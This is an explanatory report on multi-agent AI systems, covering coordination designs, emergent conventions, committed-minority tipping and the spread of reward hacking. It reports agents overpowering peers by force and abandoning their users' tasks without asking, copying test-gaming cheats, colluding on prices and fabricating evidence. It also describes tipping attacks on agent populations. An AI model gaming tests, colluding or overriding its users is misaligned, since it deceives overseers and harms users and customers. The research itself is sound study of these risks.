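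The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system. Until then, each agent had picked a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one big test, so all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had an established compiler, GCC, handle most of the Linux files and left a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to lie in that selection. This change to the test let each agent work on a different bug without anyone assigning the bugs. Carlini also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation.

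*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeLM, a more general version of this approach, and compares it with coordinators running on the same models. The first agent suggests how to divide the work, then any agent can add a task to a queue or claim one. Software enforces the claims and shows which agents are still running. Agents post findings, failed attempts and unfinished code to a shared record, and each produces its own complete solution. The table gives average results on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. In the coordinator rows, the main agent could launch helpers with the coding tool's built-in feature.

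| Model and arrangement | Success | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent | 72% | 27 | $9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, coordinator | 72% | 20 | $26 |
| GPT-6 Astra, DeLM with two agents | 85% | 17 | $14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, DeLM with four agents | 82% | 13 | $24 |
| Opus 5.5, one agent | 82% | 131 | $20 |
| Opus 5.5, coordinator | 80% | 139 | $31 |
| Opus 5.5, DeLM with two agents | 93% | 65 | $18 |
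| Opus 5.5, DeLM with four agents | 89% | 53 | $30 |

The coordinators spent much of their time waiting. On one task, the coordinator waited for helpers 73 percent of the time, while four DeLM agents waited only 2 percent of the time and finished 5.5 times faster. On a second set of ten tasks, adding helpers reduced Opus 5.5's success rate from 72 to 50 percent, often because the coordinator delayed submitting its work until time ran out.

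DeLM's advantage depended on agents knowing what the others were doing. In one run, an agent saw that another had just claimed the measurements it was adjusting, so it switched to a different part of the design. When Mao and colleagues hid the agents' activity from one another, two agents took longer than one. On Terminal-Bench, four agents succeeded slightly less often than two, because each agent relied more on parts built by others and one defect could spread to several solutions.

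These single agents already succeeded far more than 45 percent of the time, so by Kim and colleagues' rule, a team should not have done better. The peer agents in Kim and colleagues' study debated in rounds under a fixed budget, while DeLM's agents never had to wait for a round to end. However, the comparison used only 20 tasks, chosen because they take a long time. On Terminal-Bench, success with GPT-6 Astra varied so much between runs that the gain in speed is better established than the gain in accuracy.

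A much larger experiment supports mixing central and local control. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight arrangements on 25,000 tasks, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. A hybrid called Sequential did 14 percent better than a coordinator and, in a smaller pilot, 44 percent better than a fully decentralized one. Agents devised their own roles and sometimes declined tasks that didn't suit them. Lin similarly concluded that agents with too little structure duplicate work and drift, while too much structure makes a system fragile.

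### When the instructions conflict

All these projects had a solution that could satisfy everyone. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents running on the same model had to rewrite one program in different languages, and no solution could satisfy them all because only one version could end up in use. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested and sorted the outcomes into four groups. A conflict ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a resolution. The fourth group was conflicts that never ended.

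With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, although in some Mythos episodes one agent won by force and then reversed its actions. Anthropic therefore warns against assuming that more capable models coordinate better, since they can also use force sooner.

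Agents that reached a truce often explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. One agent favored a contest that it expected its own language to win. The losers gave up the task their users had set them, which ended the conflict without anyone asking those users. A coordinator that saw all three instructions at the start could have recognized that they were incompatible, but it would still have needed a person to choose between them.

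### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can develop a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that about 10,000 agents were running at once in the group that found the proof. Agents could message only others in their own group. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

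OpenAI's staff directed much of this from outside the groups. They chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups, so that some tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches and replaced the model with a further trained version during the run.

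OpenAI passed ideas between the groups by using Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights, which then went into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. OpenAI does not describe how the 10,000 agents in that group divided the work or whether some of them directed others. The run is therefore good evidence that a very large group can work on one problem, but not that it can do so without a coordinator.

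OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The work also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the agents' output on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. By the same method, the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group, so nobody can tell how many of the 10,000 agents the proof needed.

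### Matching the arrangement to the task

Communication overhead limits how large a team can usefully become. Kim and colleagues found that a team of n agents took about 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 reasoning turns. By this formula, five agents take about 51 turns and ten take about 157, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. With a fixed budget, each agent has little room for its own reasoning once the team has more than three or four members. They tested at most nine agents, and their formula may not hold for groups that communicate in other ways.

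Much larger groups have avoided this overhead by communicating little. Cursor's workers report only to the planner that set their task. OpenAI's agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. DeLM's agents see only what is new each time they check the shared record. Reading the record accounted for 2 to 4 percent of the total cost with Opus 5.5 and 8 to 18 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

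Independent agents are enough when the parts of a task do not affect one another and someone can check each result separately. A shared record becomes useful when agents can choose where to work and learn from what others have tried. A single agent is usually better when every step depends on the one before. In most software projects, agents can write the parts separately, but the parts have to fit together. At least one agent, either a coordinator or a well-informed peer, therefore needs to know what the connected parts require of each other. On long tasks, a coordinator can delay the other agents, and a task queue with enforced claims has done better in the small tests so far.

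Agents have less need for a coordinator when they can easily check their own work. Carlini's agents could do this with the compiler's tests, but they needed a new test as soon as the old ones no longer distinguished one bug from another. Anthropic's game builders had no comparable test of whether a game was enjoyable, with or without a chief.

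## How agent populations settle on shared conventions

Agents have to coordinate on some choices that have no correct answer, like which side of the road to drive on. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that everyone follows because the others do. Groups of AI agents can form conventions without anyone proposing them. Which convention they settle on can depend on the model, the size of the group and who communicates with whom.

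### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which a group has to agree on a name although its members only ever meet in pairs. Each agent keeps a list of words, which starts empty. The classic version repeats these steps:

1. Pick two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker sends a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
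3. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

No agent can see the whole group or tell which word is most common. The table shows four agents' lists after each meeting in a game.

| Meeting | Word sent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A to B | lamp | lamp | lamp | – | – |
| 2. C to D | moon | lamp | lamp | moon | moon |
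| 3. B to C | lamp | lamp | lamp | moon, lamp | moon |
| 4. D to A | moon | lamp, moon | lamp | moon, lamp | moon |
| 5. A to C | lamp | lamp | lamp | lamp | moon |
| 6. B to D | lamp | lamp | lamp | lamp | moon, lamp |
| 7. C to D | lamp | lamp | lamp | lamp | lamp |

After the fourth meeting, each word is on three of the four agents' lists. Agent A, which has both words, happens to send "lamp" next. If it had sent "moon", three of the four agents would have had only "moon" on their lists, and "moon" would probably have won. The winner therefore depends on chance, as it did when ants settled on one of two equally long branches.

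When any agent can meet any other, the number of meetings needed for agreement grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, according to De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. A group 100 times as large needs about 1,000 times as many meetings, or ten times as many per agent.

### Language models as players

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 language-model agents played a version of this game. In each meeting, two agents each chose a letter at the same time from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the points from its last five meetings. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned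 a larger group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement across the group.

Groups running on each of four models, the newest from 2024, settled on a single letter. Several letters were about equally popular at first, then one quickly took over. This took at most 15 population rounds with three of the models. If a population round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 30 meetings per agent. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, and groups choosing among 26 letters reached agreement too.

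### How a group acquires a preference

In these experiments, groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although equally good letters should be chosen equally often. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on "A", because nearly every agent picked it at the start. But when they chose from a list of ten letters that left out "A", groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 still favored particular letters, even though the individual agents showed no significant preference in their first choice.

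Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in a simpler game, in which Llama 3.1 agents chose between only the letters Q and M. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one meeting, agents almost always kept their letter if it had matched the other agent's and switched if it had not. Overall, they still chose the two letters about equally often.

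A bias toward M appeared in the third meeting. Agents that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, unbiased agents would choose Q 85 percent of the time, but these agents chose it only 45 percent of the time. After one match and then one mismatch on the same letter, agents also stayed with M more often than with Q, in 16 percent of cases compared with 6 percent.

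In the third meeting, agents chose M 56 percent of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. More meetings then ended in a match on M, and as agents remembered more successes with M, they chose it even more often. The preference therefore came from how the model reacts to certain histories. Testing a single agent on many made-up histories could reveal it, but asking an agent with no history to pick a letter would not. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests) also developed a collective bias, so instruction training cannot be the only cause.

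### Why larger groups are more predictable

The same effect occurs with words that matter more than letters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used eleven pairs of words from a test for social stereotypes, such as "she" and "he". Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For instance, single Llama 3.1 agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same initial tendencies across four models, yet groups running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

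To study very large groups, the team simulated agents that drew their choices from a table instead of calling a language model each time. An agent that remembers up to five meetings, in which both agents choose one of two words, can have only 1,365 different histories. For each history, the team recorded in the table how likely each model was to choose either word. The results closely matched those of groups that called the model directly.

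Larger groups favored the same word more consistently. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won 63, 72, 98 and 100 percent of runs at four increasing group sizes. The group size at which one word always wins ranged from two agents for one pair of words to about 10,000 for another.

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can give either word a lead that quickly spreads to everyone. In a large group, such accidents mostly cancel out, and the slight bias in how agents react to their histories has time to build up. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

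dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the second counts those arriving. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. For many pairs of words, a group already using either word would keep it, but a group starting with empty memories always ends up with the favored one.

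Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents did not always agree, and remained divided over two pairs of words. Flint and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents that could see the state of the whole population stopped reaching agreement above a certain group size. However, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that in opinion experiments with 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink.

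### Who meets whom

In all these naming games, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbors. They reused the tables of choices from Flint and colleagues, so their results describe GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all well behind the models of late 2026.

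For three of the four models, agreement was fastest when all agents could interact with each other and slowest when each agent had only four neighbors. With QwQ-32B, agreement took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long in the four-neighbor network as in a fully connected group, and the largest delay was for "she" and "he". Most of the delay disappeared with 16 neighbors per agent, when no pair of words took more than 1.8 times as long as in a fully connected group. Llama 3.1 followed no consistent pattern, and for three pairs of words its fully connected groups were the slowest to agree.

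The network can also change which word wins. When any two of 1,000 GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of runs, and in larger groups it won every run. When each agent had four fixed neighbors, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents, 95 percent with 10,000 and 100 percent with 100,000. Chance cannot explain this reversal, because chance matters less in larger groups, yet the reversal grew stronger. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, only one other, GPT-4o's choice between "tall" and "short", had different winners on different networks.

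Restricting which agents could meet sometimes made agreement possible. Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did when each had four fixed neighbors. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbors before every meeting, the agents again failed to agree. Agreement in this case therefore required repeated meetings with the same few partners. In most other cases, reshuffling sped up agreement, because fixed neighbors can hold on to a local word that the rest of the population does not use.

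### What agents remember

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) found in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* that the best length of memory depends on the network. They ran the game 432 times with 16 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each connected to three others. Half of the networks linked all the agents by short paths, and the other half grouped them into clusters with longer paths between them. They call the clustered networks "centralized", although these had no coordinator. The table shows how many meetings passed before the number of letters in use stabilized, and how often partners matched at the end.

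| Network | Meetings remembered | Meetings until stable | Final matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Short paths | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Clustered | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Clustered | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

In networks with short paths between agents, a long memory slows agreement because agents keep responding to old meetings that no longer reflect what others do. In clustered networks, a long memory helps each cluster settle quickly, but often on different letters. Most meetings then succeed even though the group remains divided. Agents that connect two clusters match least often because their neighbors use different letters.

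Agents seem to need some memory of their partners' choices to settle on a convention. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) tested groups of ten agents on made-up words. Without a record of their partners' words, the agents failed to agree in all 45 runs. With a record, groups running on each of five models agreed at least briefly in every run.

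Agreement did not always last. Groups running on Qwen2.5-14B ended in agreement in only 6 of 18 runs, while groups on the larger Qwen2.5-32B did so in all 18. The smaller model gave too much weight to its latest meeting. When two earlier records showed one word and the latest showed another, it favored the latest word in 92 percent of tests, compared with 25 percent for the larger model.

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, whereas agents in ordinary use will often run on different ones. Saab and Abdallah found that agents running on each of two models can form conventions among themselves but still fail to form one when the two groups are mixed. In one mixed group, agents running on the Yi model met the others often but adopted the other agent's word after only 1.5 to 3 percent of disagreements. Pairing agents only with others that had similar preferences also kept mixed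 groups divided, even when every agent took part in every round.

More randomness in a model's output can also either slow agreement or speed it up. De Nobili and colleagues used small language models only for the hearer's decision in the classic game, which depends on whether a word is already on the hearer's list. More randomness slowed agreement with Llama 3.1 8B, which began to accept unfamiliar words as if they were already on the list. It sped up agreement with Phi-3, whose agents had been accumulating long lists of words without settling on any. These errors may reflect the prompt's wording as much as the models, because the question was unclearly phrased as whether to add the word to the list.

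### Do the agents really influence one another?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents may simply be reproducing published research, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about games like this one. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had matched. Fewer predicted that all players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the outcome alone can't show whether agents formed a convention or reproduced a known result. They suggest testing models on an entirely new game or examining their internal workings, though they consider neither an easy solution.

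Another objection is that the simulation makes agents drop their other words after a match, which makes further matches on the same word almost automatic. Later work largely answers this objection. In the model that Flint and colleagues used, agents remember their last five meetings whether or not their words matched, and nearly all groups still agreed.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that models may recognize the game but deny that this explains the results. They asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The models also recommended repeating the first choice that matches, which would prevent general agreement because different pairs would stick to different words. Agents cannot learn from the theory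 which letter to favor, yet groups with no initial preference favored particular letters. Agents could also abandon an established convention when a few members persistently used another word, whereas agents following a memorized script would keep it.

These replies show that the agents respond to one another, although training text about such games may well affect how they respond. Even if it does, the agents still influence one another. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students, who have studied coordination games, are more likely to reach the outcomes that theory predicts. Other experiments support the view that interaction matters. Saab and Abdallah ended agreement by removing partners' words from agents' histories, and Passaro and colleagues reversed which convention won by changing only which agents could meet.

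Agents can nevertheless agree without influencing one another, as they largely did when they all chose "A". Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a way to detect this in discussions where agents rate a claim from 0 to 100. The test starts groups at different average opinions and checks whether their final averages differ too. Let m₀ be the initial average, m* the final one, and p the opinion that the model holds on its own. Then

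m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp

The number κ measures how strongly the model's own opinion, p, overrides the group's. If κ is 0, the final average equals the initial one, so the agents have only averaged their views. If κ is 1, the agents end at p wherever they began, so they would have agreed without any discussion.

On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, agents based on four models from 2026 mostly averaged their views. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the results depended on the model. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 started at an average rating of about 48 and ended about 46 points lower, close to the model's own rating of 2. GPT-5.5 groups also fell by about 46 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro groups by 18. Gemini 3.5 Flash groups hardly moved from their starting average. Their consensus was the most genuine by Yang's test, but it left them about halfway between rejecting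 and accepting the claim. Real mutual influence therefore does not indicate that a group will reach a good answer.

To check whether the lower end of the scale was causing these results, Yang used facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water. Groups running on Qwen 3.7 Max moved to the same answer whether they started well below or well above it. The experiments had only 6 to 10 agents. Influence also depended on the form of the exchange. DeepSeek agents moved furthest toward a single neighbor's number but remained divided when six of them argued in writing. Claude agents moved least toward a single neighbor's number but reached agreement in the written discussions. Findings about influence in one setting may therefore not apply to others, including the naming game.

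A comparable check for the naming game is to run it many times and see whether different words win. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes this one of three tests for whether shared behavior is a norm. The other two are whether members come to behave alike and whether they maintain the behavior through rewards or punishments. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" pass the repetition test in small groups, where "White" won over a third of the runs in the smallest group shown. They fail it in large groups, where "African" always won. Single agents had no initial preference between the two words, so the agents in large groups did influence one another and were not simply repeating what each would have chosen alone.

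## How small groups and bad habits spread through a population

An agent that abandons an established convention on its own stops matching its partners, so it usually returns to the common choice. But the members of a committed minority always promote the same option, whatever the others do. If there are enough of them, everyone else eventually switches to that option. The smallest share of the population that can cause this switch is called the critical mass.

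### Why there is a threshold

Suppose that in every round, each ordinary agent meets three others at random, and in the next round uses the word most of them used. At the start, everyone uses "lamp" except the committed minority, who always use "moon". An ordinary agent changes to "moon" only after meeting at least two agents that use it, which seldom happens while "moon" users are rare. But each agent that changes makes such meetings more likely. If q is the share of the whole population using "moon" in one round, the share of ordinary agents using it in the next is 3q² − 2q³. The table shows that share over time for two sizes of minority.

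| Round | 10% committed | 12% committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 7% | 16% |
| 20 | 7% | 28% |
| 30 | 7% | 98% |

With 10 percent committed to "moon", agents soon return to "lamp" as fast as others leave it. With 12 percent, slightly more leave than return in every round, and after a slow start most of the population switches within ten rounds. The critical mass in this model is one-ninth, or about 11 percent. After round 30 the committed members could leave and "moon" would survive, because an agent using "lamp" would now fail to match the others.

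The threshold depends on a model's assumptions. Theoretical models put the critical mass between 10 and 40 percent, according to Passaro and colleagues. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that it also changes when agents meet in groups instead of pairs. The usual figure for people is 25 percent, from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues described in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). The researchers had 194 people play an online naming game in ten groups, then added bots that kept using a new name and made up between 15 and 35 percent of a group.

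Language models vary far more. In the naming games that Flint Ashery and colleagues ran, the critical mass ranged from 2 to 67 percent depending on the model, so at the upper end the committed members were a majority.

### Where the committed agents sit

Those figures for language models come from well-mixed populations, in which any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass on networks, using the same simulated agents as in their study of how conventions form. They started every ordinary agent with a memory of five successful meetings using the established word, and added a fixed share of agents that always used the other word. They ran each game 200 times, then raised the share if the population switched in fewer than half of the runs and lowered it otherwise. They repeated this until they knew the critical mass to within about one percentage point.

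In the most uneven network, half of the 10,000 agents had four or five neighbors, while the hubs, the best-connected 2.5 percent, had 36 to 100. The table gives the median result over four models and eleven word pairs, with each word in a pair tested as the established one.

| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass | Agents out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 260 |
| Random | 16.0% | 1,600 |
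| Poorly connected agents | 34.9% | 3,490 |

These minorities differ much less in their share of meetings than in their number of agents. The average agent in this network has 8.6 neighbors, and the average hub has about 55. If every link is equally likely to be used, 260 hubs fill about 16 percent of the places in all meetings. So do 1,600 agents at random positions, and 3,490 poorly connected agents fill about 18 percent. A minority therefore seems to need roughly a sixth of these places to overturn a convention, and it needs the fewest agents when they are hubs.

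The number of committed agents needed varied widely around the medians. With Llama 3.1, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the less favored word in six of the pairs. Overturning some other conventions required at least 95 percent of the population to be committed. It usually took more committed agents to overturn the word that a population tends to choose on its own than to overturn the alternative.

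A test on a well-mixed population can make a group look safer than it is. When every agent can meet every other, position makes no difference, so the test cannot show that 260 agents in the right places have the same effect as 1,600 elsewhere. Even when its members are placed at random, a committed minority can often prevail with fewer agents on a network. With Phi-4, displacing the preferred word typically took a committed minority of 29 percent in a fully connected population, but only 13 percent when each agent had four fixed neighbors.

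Uneven exposure is a likely reason. If 13 percent of agents are committed and scattered at random, about 8 percent of agents have at least two committed agents among their four neighbors. These agents hear the new word in at least half of their meetings, so they can switch early and pass it on. In a well-mixed population, each agent hears it in only about 13 percent of its meetings at first. However, words were easier to displace on the four-neighbor network in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction. Displacing Llama 3.1's preferred words took a committed group of 31 percent on that network, compared with 24 percent in a fully connected population.

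To carry out this kind of attack, an attacker only has to place ordinary, persistent agents where many others will meet them. The attacker does not need to hack an agent or hide instructions in a message.

Passaro and colleagues allowed only two words. With three or more, an attacker may be able to reach its goal by first moving the group to another convention. This is the subject of *Indirect tipping: a social attack surface in AI agent populations* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that moving a group directly from A to C takes a committed minority of 30 percent, while moving it from A to B takes 5 percent and from B to C takes 10 percent. An attacker with 10 percent of the agents could then have them promote B first and C afterwards. Passaro and colleagues note that larger sets of conventions open indirect routes that change how many agents an attack requires. An attacker may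 therefore need fewer agents than the critical mass measured for a direct switch.

### Copying a cheat

Agents can also copy behavior that their instructions forbid, such as reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

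Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent might write code that recognizes the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer it expects.

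In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. Vaid varied the record's contents, including how many teammates had cheated, whether their code was labeled accepted or rejected, and whether anyone had posted a warning. The table combines several of the experiments, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
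| A cheat labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Most agents copied the cheat when there was no reviewer and the record only labeled it as rejected.

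One of Vaid's two explanations for the copying is that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and some agents said this in their written reasoning. The experiments support it, because changing only the label changed how many agents cheated. A single sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, even though they worked alone and had nothing to copy. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with an empty record.

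A cheat also shows teammates how to cheat. Since every correct solution failed, a teammate's cheat could be the only working example in the record, and labeling it as rejected does not remove its code. This would explain why rejection helped so little. It also makes the percentages less informative about ordinary work, where an honest solution can usually pass.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat if they got no warning, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. The warning had to reach agents as a chat message, because a note that an honest teammate left in the record above their own code made almost no difference.

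Vaid tested whether a cheat spreads beyond one team by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds when these honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

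Copying probably explains only part of that gap. Seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test led 14 percent of agents to cheat even when no one had shown them how, and some agents in the networks cheated before any of their neighbors did. But being in a large group did not by itself lead to much cheating, since 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

The habit of cheating did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem went on to cheat in 70 percent of cases on a second problem whose record was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70 to 39 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The tendency to cheat therefore depended largely on what was still in an agent's working memory.

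### Why a cheat needs no critical mass

A convention can resist a minority below the critical mass because an agent that adopts a new word before others do loses points until they follow. Cheating can spread from a single visible example, since an agent that copies it passes the test even if nobody else cheats. One accepted example raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9 to 86 percent with the older GPT-4.1. Two more examples added comparatively little.

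A changed convention and a spreading cheat also call for different defenses. Agents' only reason to prefer "lamp" to "moon" is that others use it, so nobody can show that the new word is wrong. When an agent cheats, an honest agent can point to the rule it broke, and an operator can remove the reward for cheating by correcting the test.

Some harmful behavior combines features of cheats and conventions. In networks of agents that Microsoft studied, an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim. Other agents then supported the claim with convincing but fabricated evidence. One message was enough to start this, as with a cheat, but each repetition gave later agents more reason to go along, as with a convention.

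Outside such experiments, agents have also used their peers' behavior to justify their own. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because of "peers doing it", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### Other models and other owners

Tipping results for one model do not carry over well to another. In a fully connected population, the median critical mass for displacing a preferred word was 17 percent with GPT-4o and 44 percent with QwQ-32B. Passaro and colleagues ran each population on a single model, so their figures do not describe mixed groups. Mixed groups could be harder to tip, since some that Saab and Abdallah tested stayed divided even though agents running on different models met often. Agents that do not adopt other models' words would resist an attacker's word, but they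 could also act as a committed minority without anyone intending it.

Cheating spread more widely across models. Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open-weight ones, though only from 17 to 58 percent in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result does not show that Anthropic's models are generally resistant. A mixed team may therefore contain some agents that copy a cheat and others that report it, and the same model may do either in different settings.

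Neither the tipping simulations nor the cheating experiments gave agents different owners. Having different owners could limit copying, since the agents may not see one another's work or be judged by the same test. It could also create committed minorities, because an agent whose owner forbids it to accept certain terms behaves like a committed member. A company with many such agents in well-connected positions might shift what the others treat as normal.

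Simulated markets provide some evidence that agents acting for competitors can settle on a harmful practice. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes to harmless-looking wording in their instructions affected how far prices rose. The result resembles a convention, because each agent's price depends on how it expects the others to respond, but it costs customers money. The agents reached it just by responding to one another's prices, without a shared record.

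## When many agents judge better than one, and when they do not

Copying and conventions can bring a large group of agents to agree, but many decisions also have a right answer. The classic reason to expect a large group to find it is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of members, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and no member's mistakes depend on another's. The majority is then right with probability

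P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. If three members are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 percent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 percent, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 such members, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, and with 101, about 98 percent.

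Under the theorem, a majority vote improves on individual judgment only if p, each member's chance of being right, is above one half. When each member is right just 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. The theorem also requires that members' errors be independent. This condition matters as much for citizens as for agents, but copies of the same language model are especially likely to break it.

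### Shared mistakes

Correlated errors are mistakes that members of a group tend to make together, so that adding members corrects little. Let r be the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone always errs on the same questions. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent members:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

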